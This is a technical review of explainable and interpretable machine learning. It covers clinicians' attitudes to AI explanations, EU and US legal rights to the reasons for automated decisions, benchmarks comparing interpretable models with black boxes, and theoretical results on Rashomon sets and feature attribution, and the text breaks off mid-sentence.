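The claim that doctors insist on explanations goes back to Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems* (1981). Edward Shortliffe had built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by following written rules and could show a doctor which rules it had used. The physicians who answered the paper's questionnaire rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of such a program, ahead of never making a mistake. Some of them had taken a course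 on medical computing, so they may have been unusually interested in how the programs worked.

Providing explanations did not make MYCIN less accurate, because it could print the rules it already used. Later surveys have also often left out the possible loss of accuracy. In one cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked to weigh explanation against accuracy.

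In a vignette study, researchers describe invented cases, vary several details at once, and work out which details changed people's ratings, instead of asking people directly what they value. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, gave 275 Spanish health professionals 16 such descriptions of clinical AI. A familiar interface raised trust most (a coefficient of 0.71), followed by agreement among colleagues (0.64) and explainability (0.63). Stated accuracy had much less effect (0.10).

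The clinicians may still have cared about accuracy. The coefficient depends on how far apart the accuracy figures in the descriptions were, and few people would trust a system much more for being 92% accurate instead of 90%. Ríos-Díaz also attributes 80.3% of the total effect to details about process, such as explainability and supervision, and the rest to details about outcomes. But five of the eight details were about process, so process would have accounted for 62.5% even if every detail had been equally strong. Even so, the result suggests that a vendor could win clinicians' trust by adding explanations and a familiar screen, without improving the system.

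Clinicians tend to put accuracy higher when asked directly. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six health professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, though respondents consistently wanted explanations too. Professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* also treated accuracy and reliability as the main conditions for trust. Perhaps people report what they think ought to matter but then respond to other things. Clinicians may also value validation by other clinicians but pay little attention to an accuracy figure in a product description.

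Interviews show more clearly when clinicians want an explanation. One participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to open the explanation only when the prediction differed from their own judgement. This would save time but miss cases where the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. Clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought explanations were more necessary for a difficult diagnosis than for allocating beds, and two thought junior staff needed them most.

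Doctors may also want explanations because they are accountable for the result. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about this, and point out that physicians are ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to their patients. An explanation that did not improve a doctor's accuracy could still help the doctor justify a decision to a patient or a court. The experiments on reliance did not measure that benefit.

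Patients have less need to understand an AI system if they trust the person using it. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, only 43.6% of 13,496 patients trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis. The men interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* did not think it essential to know how the AI worked, and a professional's endorsement was often enough for them. But they trusted professionals partly because professionals could explain test results and treatments.

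Patients may also prefer a different kind of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study that gave clinical scenarios to physicians and to proxies for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

### How organisations use explanations

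Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). The organisations that used explanations mostly gave them to their own engineers, who wanted to debug models. Few gave them to the people affected by the models' decisions. This matches the case reports, in which explanations were most useful to people looking for a fault.

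Engineers can misread explanations too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with SHAP and an additive model, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, so even an additive model helps only people who can read its graphs. The findings are more credible because two of the researchers, Harsha Nori and Rich Caruana, had helped develop the additive models.

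More recent interviews suggest that builders and users still want different things. Mingels (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output, and reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

Many doctors already use AI, although many of the models in clinical use are hard for clinicians to interpret. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in their practice in late 2024. Some of this use is probably paperwork rather than diagnosis, so the survey doesn't show that doctors accept models they can't easily interpret for the highest-stakes decisions.

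### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is ambiguous about whether a company must describe how its model works in general or tell a person why it decided against them. Under Article 15, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision itself, but recitals are not binding. Van der Veer and colleagues noted in 2021 that legislators had removed the right to an explanation from the binding articles.

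A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer might not pay. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that Article 15 of the GDPR gives such a person a right to an explanation. The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data.

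The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The ruling therefore comes closer to requiring reasons for a decision than an account of the whole model, and a bank can comply while using a black box. The bank only has to rerun the model with one missed payment instead of two to tell the hypothetical loan applicant whether that would have made a difference. A SHAP figure would not show whether the decision would have changed.

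Article 15 ties this right to decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision. The court had already made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This is again a right to be given reasons, and it applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 13 comes closest to regulating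 the model itself. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

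The effect on Article 86 is debatable. The article belongs to the Act's rules on remedies, which were due to apply from August 2026, and not to its chapter on high-risk systems. But the right covers only high-risk systems, which that chapter defines. Even if the right already applies, an employer or lender may struggle to honour it while developers have no duty to make the system's output interpretable.

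### Refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, but lenders do not have to describe the model.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. This is close to a requirement of faithfulness. A bank could not lawfully use the text generator from the first section, which wrote sensible letters unconnected to the model. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence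 was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Even when a model is fully readable, the principal reasons for a decision depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The commentary lets a lender use either all applicants or only those who narrowly passed. In the additive model, the applicant scored −0.9 for missed payments and −0.6 for debt. If all applicants average −0.2 and −0.3 on these inputs, the applicant falls short by 0.7 on missed payments and 0.3 on debt, so missed payments come first. If those who narrowly passed average −0.8 and −0.1, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.5, so debt comes first. Both rankings describe the model accurately, but they would lead the applicant to work on different things.

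In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, stated in a circular that a lender cannot excuse a failure to give reasons by saying that its model is too complex to explain. The circular is only guidance and the bureau can withdraw it, but removing the duty to give reasons would take a new law because that duty is in the Act itself. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, and did not include changes to the duty to give reasons.

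## Benchmarks comparing interpretable and black-box models

European and American law lets a bank use a black-box model as long as it can give reasons for its decisions. Whether the bank should choose an interpretable model instead depends partly on how much accuracy it would lose. A common picture of this loss comes from a chart in which more accurate methods are harder to explain. DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, used the chart in 2016 to announce a programme on explainable AI. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubts that a real version would be fair if it compared a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

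Rudin's own claim is about structured data, such as tables whose columns are meaningful variables like age or income. She writes that complex classifiers often perform no better than much simpler ones on such data when the variables are well prepared. The statistician David Hand reported a similar result more than a decade earlier. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), he found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets.

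### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin compares it with this list of rules, which a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
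- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. At λ = 0.005, an extra rule must correct at least 0.5% of the training cases to be included. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking each one. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

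*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares interpretable rule lists with COMPAS, a black-box model, on ten test sets. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so this difference is too small to favor either. Both gave false alarms much more often for black people than for white people.

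The comparison is good evidence that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy of COMPAS, but weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could follow it if the company published it. The 66.0% also depends on the researchers' decision to count every medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. And both methods are wrong about a third of the time, which may mean that no model, however complex, can predict arrests well from such records.

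### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public competition in explainable machine learning. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 variables each. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

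Their entry, which Rudin co-wrote, was a two-layer additive model. It assigns points for each variable, adds them up within groups of related variables, and combines the group scores into a predicted risk. One variable is an external risk estimate, which is higher for safer borrowers. The model adds 0.782 points if this estimate is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. Anyone with a recorded estimate also gets −1.094 points. An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all four conditions and receives 1.799 points, while an applicant with an estimate of 78 receives 0.768 − 1.094 = −0.326. Training does not allow negative points for the thresholds, so a worse external estimate can never lower the predicted risk.

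Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on the FICO contest data, and her team's entry won a recognition award. She takes the contest as proof that many people believe in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. FICO's announcement, however, describes the task as building models that were both accurate and explainable.

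The team's workshop paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), explains why the result was to be expected. The 23 variables were already meaningful, so an algorithm did not have to construct useful ones. In such cases, most algorithms perform about equally well. One variable, the external risk estimate, is itself a risk score, as its name implies, so someone else had done part of the modelling before the contest began.

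### How an explainable boosting machine learns

The strongest interpretable method in common use for tables is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It is an additive model like the one for the loan applicant, and its curves are built up from thousands of very small decision trees. Suppose a city wants to predict how many bicycles people will rent each hour, and the average is 190. Training starts by predicting 190 for every hour and then goes through these steps (the figures are invented):

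1. The program works out the error for each hour. If people rented 390 bicycles at 8 a.m. on Monday, the prediction was 200 too low.
2. It fits a small tree to the errors using one input, say temperature. If predictions for hours above 15°C are 60 too low on average, the tree gives +60 there.
3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the temperature curve. With a fraction of 1%, the curve rises by 0.6 above 15°C.
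4. It recalculates the errors, moves to the next input, such as the time of day, and keeps cycling through all the inputs thousands of times.

The steps are small because inputs overlap. Warm hours are often daytime hours, so a full step for temperature would credit it with some of the effect of the time of day. When training ends, the program adds up the trees for each input into a single curve, and the trees are no longer needed. The procedure is the same for a yes-or-no outcome, except that the curves add up to log-odds.

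A sum of separate curves cannot represent an 8 a.m. that is busy on working days but quiet on Sundays, so an EBM can add terms for pairs of inputs. The program keeps the single curves fixed, looks for the pairs that best account for the remaining errors, and trains a two-way table for each pair.

*BAM* (Koike, 2026) reports that adding these pairs cut an EBM's typical error (root mean squared error) by about half on a bicycle-rental dataset, from 99.8 to 49.4. A linear model had an error of 141.9.

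Koike doubts that people can really read such a model, because its curves and tables often have sharp, irregular bumps that nobody can check against what they know about the subject. There are also many of them, since the software's default setting allows five pair terms per input, or up to 65 for the 13 inputs in the bicycle data. Koike's alternative uses only 15 terms and forces each into the shape of a single smooth hill or valley. Its error on the bicycle data was 66.0. The trade-off here is between two models that both count as interpretable.

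### Comparisons on many datasets

Single examples like COMPAS could be unusual, so broader comparisons are more informative. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tried many settings for each model, 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This rules out the smooth decline in the DARPA chart, but interpretable models could still perform slightly worse on average, or much worse on a few datasets.

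Billa and colleagues covered many more datasets, 137 with a number to predict and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. All 16 of their methods are interpretable, so the study helps with choosing among interpretable methods but does not measure the gap between them and black boxes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance about which to pick.

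*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) shows how much the gap varies. The table compares two old interpretable methods with XGBoost, a black-box model that combines many decision trees. Scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and weights every category equally.

| Task | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
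| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income above or below a threshold | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

The pattern fits Rudin's condition about meaningful variables. The gap is small for credit and income, where each column means something by itself, and large for gestures, where the inputs are 32 numerical measurements of movement. But the table leaves out EBMs and other modern interpretable models, so it probably overstates the performance loss that readability requires.

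### Tabular foundation models

The black boxes in Rudin's comparisons were mostly neural networks, random forests and boosted trees such as XGBoost. The strongest black boxes for tabular data are now foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A user supplies the labelled rows of a new table, and the model predicts the unlabelled ones without further training.

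TabArena is a public leaderboard that compares such models with older methods on 51 datasets. It treats each dataset as a match between two models and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the standings of 99 entries from October 2026. The older methods below are in their strongest form, for which the organisers tried many settings and combined several of the resulting models. The last column shows how much lower the best model's error was, averaged over all the datasets.

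| Model | All 51 datasets (Elo) | 38 classification datasets (Elo) | 13 regression datasets (Elo) | How much lower the best model's error was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

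Overall, the EBM beats the random forest, which Breiman gave an F for interpretability, but it loses to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. The black boxes' lead has grown quickly. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the leaderboard, the top model was 277 points ahead of the EBM. Kumo-Tabular is now 703 points ahead, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) places a newer version of another foundation model, LimiX-2, even higher.

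Elo exaggerates the practical difference, because a model gets the same credit for a narrow win as for a large one. The error column is a better guide, and it implies that LightGBM's errors are roughly 4% lower than the EBM's, while Kumo-Tabular's are roughly 17% lower than the EBM's. For yes-or-no outcomes, the leaderboard measures error as 1 minus AUC, so a 17% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.900 to 0.917.

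Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees but less well against the newest foundation models. She could reply that no leaderboard tests her claim, which was about projects in which an analyst keeps improving the variables. Leaderboards run every method automatically on a fixed table.

Some researchers are trying to make foundation models more interpretable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of tabular foundation models so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the labelled rows. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed as well as existing ones. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant, because the layers that determine this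 are as opaque as before.

### A small gap in numbers of errors

AUC is a poor measure of how many people a performance gap affects, because it measures how often a model ranks pairs of cases correctly, while people make decisions about individual cases. A model with an AUC of 0.900 instead of 0.917 puts about 170 more of every 10,000 pairs in the wrong order.

Accuracy converts directly. On the income data, Elhadri and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.0% for their own interpretable neural network and 85.7% for a black-box network called TabM. Among 10,000 people, the interpretable model would make 1,500 mistakes and TabM 1,430, a difference of 70. (The TabM figure comes from its developers, who divided the data differently, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the models.)

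Seventy extra mistakes would hardly matter to an advertiser, but a lender making them could wrongly refuse loans to 70 people. The difference in total mistakes also doesn't show how often the models disagree. If TabM corrected 300 of the interpretable model's mistakes and made 230 new ones, the difference would still be 70, but a bank that switched to TabM for accuracy would change the outcome for 530 people.

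### Images and text

The pixels in a photograph aren't meaningful variables on their own. The brightness of one pixel doesn't indicate whether the picture contains a sparrow, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. For images, researchers have instead built neural networks with one interpretable stage near the end.

A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To recognise a clay-coloured sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers to pieces of earlier sparrow photographs. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. This sum is part of the model's own computation, unlike a heatmap drawn afterwards. Rudin describes such networks as about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, who introduced them in 2019, reported a loss in accuracy of at most 3.5 percentage points on photographs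 of 200 bird species. As with the weighted averages of past borrowers, the reader learns which patches the network matched but not what made them similar.

A concept bottleneck model for identifying birds first predicts named concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A birdwatcher who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct it and get a new answer. When Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this in 2020, the best such model misidentified about 20% of the birds and an ordinary network about 17.5%. On X-rays of arthritic knees, where doctors already use an agreed list of signs, the bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on how well the named concepts cover the information needed for the prediction. Someone also has to label the concepts in thousands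 of training pictures, which an ordinary network does not need.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review Rudin co-wrote, goes further and states that many computer vision techniques gain interpretability without losing accuracy. The bird results show that the loss can be small, but they do not support so broad a claim.

Text can sometimes be turned into meaningful variables. One of Elhadri and colleagues' datasets describes 4,601 emails by the frequency of certain words and characters and the length of runs of capital letters. Logistic regression scored 0.921 at spotting spam, against 0.957 for XGBoost. Counting words works for spam because a few of them give it away. It would not work for answering questions about a contract, where the order of the words matters, and the models that can do this are large language models. (Researchers have tried to train more readable language models,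 at a cost that needs separate treatment.)

### What the scores leave out

Benchmarks rarely count the work of building a model. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build them. Billa and colleagues found that methods that aim for very short models take much longer to train, and call this an "interpretability tax". In TabArena's figures from 2025, an EBM took about three times as long as LightGBM to tune and train, but then made predictions 13 times faster. Foundation models have widened the difference in effort, because a user can get predictions for a new table without training anything.

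Most scores also come from test cases that resemble the training cases. A newer leaderboard, BeyondArena, includes datasets that require models to predict later cases from earlier ones, or cases from groups absent from training. Its classification results, which Cheng and colleagues reprint, do not include an EBM. Simple models may not cope better with such changes, since the simpler COVID-19 models lost as much performance at new hospitals as the neural networks did.

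Benchmarks that use a fixed dataset don't measure how well a model helps people correct the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspections and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. She reports that interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly and exposed false assumptions about where the data came from. She gives no figure for the improvement, and an analyst might have found some of the errors with a black box and a good explanation method. In the pneumonia case, correcting the asthma rule would have lowered the model's benchmark score.

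Forms with many questions invite data-entry errors that a clean dataset does not contain. Rudin considers what happens if clerks enter 1% of the answers on COMPAS forms wrongly. Each form has 130 answers, so the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. A list of rules that needs only age, sex and prior offences gives clerks far fewer chances to make a mistake.

The greatest difficulty is the lack of an agreed measure of interpretability. Billa and colleagues consider interpretability impossible to compare objectively across different kinds of model, so they rank their methods by performance instead. Researchers usually label whole families of models as interpretable or not. Elhadri and colleagues call their network fully interpretable because each prediction is a weighted sum of components that rules can describe. To follow one decision, a reader has to inspect an average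 of about three components for the spam data, but 115 for the forest cover data. The rules are also approximate, and one covers only 45% of the cases that strongly activate its component.

A model's readability also depends on its inputs. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" was too low. Even if the formula is simple, this explains little to someone who doesn't know what the bank means by character. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each variable in two datasets. They then took the ten most useful variables and trained models on the five that people understood best, and the models remained accurate.

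Models labeled interpretable may not be easier for people to understand. Researchers tested understanding directly in two public-policy settings, for example by asking people to anticipate a model's output or name its most important variable. They found that black boxes could be as explainable to users as supposedly interpretable models, possibly because extra information about a model confused people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants did predict a short formula's output better than a black box's, so the result may depend on how short the model is. If the labels are unreliable, a benchmark can measure the performance lost by using an additive model, but not the performance lost by using a model people understand.

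These gaps matter for two rules that Rudin has proposed. The first would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies could easily escape this rule with the newest foundation models, because they could nearly always show a small lead on a benchmark, and regulators would have to decide how small a lead counts as equal. The second, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This rule needs no agreed threshold, and it would give judges, patients and borrowers a measurement of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in their own case.

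## Mathematical results on simplicity, accuracy and explanation

Interpretable models came close to black boxes on some of the benchmark tables and fell far behind on others. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show how both can happen. They assume that somebody has decided which models count as interpretable, rather than defining the term themselves, and work out what happens when a learning program can choose only from those models.

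### Approximation error and estimation error

They split a trained model's error rate on new cases into two parts:

total error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the permitted class. The estimation error is the extra error from the program picking a different model because its data is limited.

The interpretable models are part of a larger class, so the best of them cannot beat the best model overall. Restricting the choice to interpretable models therefore never lowers the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the training data by luck. In the invented loan figures below, the estimation error halves whenever the number of records quadruples, as in the standard worst-case bounds.

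| Past loans in the data | Interpretable models only | All models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% + 2% = 22% | 17% + 8% = 25% |
| 2,000 | 20% + 1% = 21% | 17% + 4% = 21% |
| 50,000 | 20% + 0.2% = 20.2% | 17% + 0.8% = 17.8% |

With 500 loans, the bank gains three percentage points of accuracy by restricting itself to interpretable models, but with 50,000 it loses 2.4 points. If some interpretable model also had an error rate of 17%, the restriction would not reduce the bank's accuracy however many loans it had.

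Breiman's hepatitis data, with only 155 patients, look like a case of the first kind. His regression on one variable made fewer errors than his regression on all 19. The smaller regression is the larger one with 18 coefficients set to zero, so the larger one's approximation error cannot be higher. It must have done worse because of estimation error or chance in such a small sample.

This argument works for any small class of models, whether or not people can read them. A developer can lower a black box's estimation error, for example by penalising large parameters, and the worst-case bounds may be far too pessimistic for a particular black box. The theory also requires the list of interpretable models to be fixed before training, so it doesn't account for an analyst who reads a fitted model, notices the asthma rule and corrects it.

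Requiring a readable rule can also increase computing time rather than reduce accuracy. Suppose a bank wants a rule of the form "refuse if A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that even when a perfect rule of this form exists, no program can reliably find a good one in reasonable time as the number of inputs grows. This assumes that two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are different, as most researchers believe. A program can find a good rule quickly if it may instead return a long list of requirements, each of the form "u or v or w". But ten yes-or-no inputs give 20 possible conditions, and so 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 such requirements. The program therefore needs more data and may return a list too long for people to read.

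### When a simple model is likely to exist

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. Breiman had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose training error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest:

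Rashomon set = all f in F with error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε

If the best model misclassifies 20% of the training cases and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that misclassifies 21% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to this set.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that a large set of accurate models is likely to contain a simple one. In the easiest version of their argument, the simple models are a random sample from the complex class. If 1% of the complex models are accurate, the chance that none of 500 simple models is accurate is about 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If only 0.01% are accurate, that chance is about 95%.

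They acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, and replace this assumption with two others. Every accurate complex model must have a simple model with similar outputs, and similar outputs must lead to similar losses. For example, a staircase with ten steps can stay within 0.05 of any curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the curve's loss is well within the tolerance, the staircase's loss will be within it too.

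The argument fails if the simple models are all clustered far from the accurate ones, or if a small change in outputs can sharply increase the loss. It also gives no assurance when the set is small. The version about error on new cases has a condition that nobody can check, because it depends on unseen data. "Simple" here means only that a model comes from a smaller class, so a person may not be able to follow it. The size of the set also depends on how people count models. For example, a formula that includes age in both years and days has infinitely many versions that make identical predictions.

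*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a rule of thumb based on an observed correlation rather than a theorem. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. In Elhadri and colleagues' results, three methods scored fairly close together on credit risk but far apart on hand gestures, so the search looks much more promising for credit risk.

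### Why noise favours simple models

Large Rashomon sets are common in records about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise in the outcomes. Whether someone is arrested within two years of leaving prison depends partly on events that no record could contain, such as finding a job.

Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of cases and model B on 13%, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. A is now wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of cases, and B on 27.8%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, so with a tolerance of 2 points, B joins the Rashomon set.

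Noise also makes learning harder, which Semenova and colleagues follow through four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors. For model A it rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.
2. Higher variance allows a wider gap between performance on training data and on new data.
3. An analyst who sees this gap in validation switches to a simpler class, such as shallower decision trees.
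4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is accurate, so an even simpler one may do as well.

They proved the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it for trees or linear models on 19 datasets. When they added noise to 12 datasets, the number of accurate trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from such experiments.

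The argument could explain why three rules matched COMPAS, since both were wrong about a third of the time. It gives little reason to expect a simple model to recognise birds well, because the labels there are mostly reliable. A's real advantage over B also depends on the source of the noise. It is only 1.8 points if chance decides the outcome itself. If clerks mistyped the outcomes, A is still 3 points better at predicting what actually happened, and the noisy test shows only part of that difference.

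Semenova and colleagues go further and call it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in high-stakes fields such as lending. Their theorems do not prove that the premise is false, and the newest foundation models' lead in TabArena gives some reason to doubt that it is.

Models in a large Rashomon set can also need different explanations. If income and tax paid carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely on income and another on tax. A faithful ranking of the inputs must put income first for one model and tax first for the other, so no single ranking can suit both unless it leaves the two inputs tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof has been checked by computer. A bank that retrains its model every month could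 therefore give the same applicant a different main reason each time, with no change in accuracy.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Attributions have a further problem even when the model stays the same. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined methods that satisfy two axioms:

- Completeness: the attributions for a case add up to the model's prediction for that case minus its average prediction over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
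- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP satisfies both, and so does Integrated Gradients. Lundberg and Lee had counted completeness among SHAP's advantages.

The difficulty arises even in a model with a single input. The two invented models below use an applicant's savings, in thousands, to predict the probability of repayment. Their predictions change smoothly between the values shown.

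| Savings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Suppose the baseline is two people, one with no savings and one with savings of 10. Both models' predictions for these two people average 0.40. For an applicant with savings of 5, completeness requires an attribution of 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10 in both models. But saving another thousand would raise the prediction to 0.55 in model A and lower it to 0.45 in model B, so nobody can tell from the attribution alone whether the applicant should save more.

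An attribution of zero is no more reliable. If model A gave 0.80 instead of 0.60 to people with savings of 10, its average would be 0.50 and the applicant's attribution would be zero, but the model would respond to a small increase in savings exactly as before.

The general proof uses the same method. Completeness makes the attribution depend on predictions far from the applicant, so Bilodeau and colleagues can change those predictions until two models with opposite behaviour near the applicant get the same attribution. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because a model may ignore all but one of them. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such functions, as neural networks are, and a baseline that includes cases outside the region in question.

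Consider a user who relies on the attribution alone to decide whether more savings would raise the prediction. Let sensitivity be the chance of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity the chance of answering no when it is no. Across all the models in the class, the worst-case values satisfy

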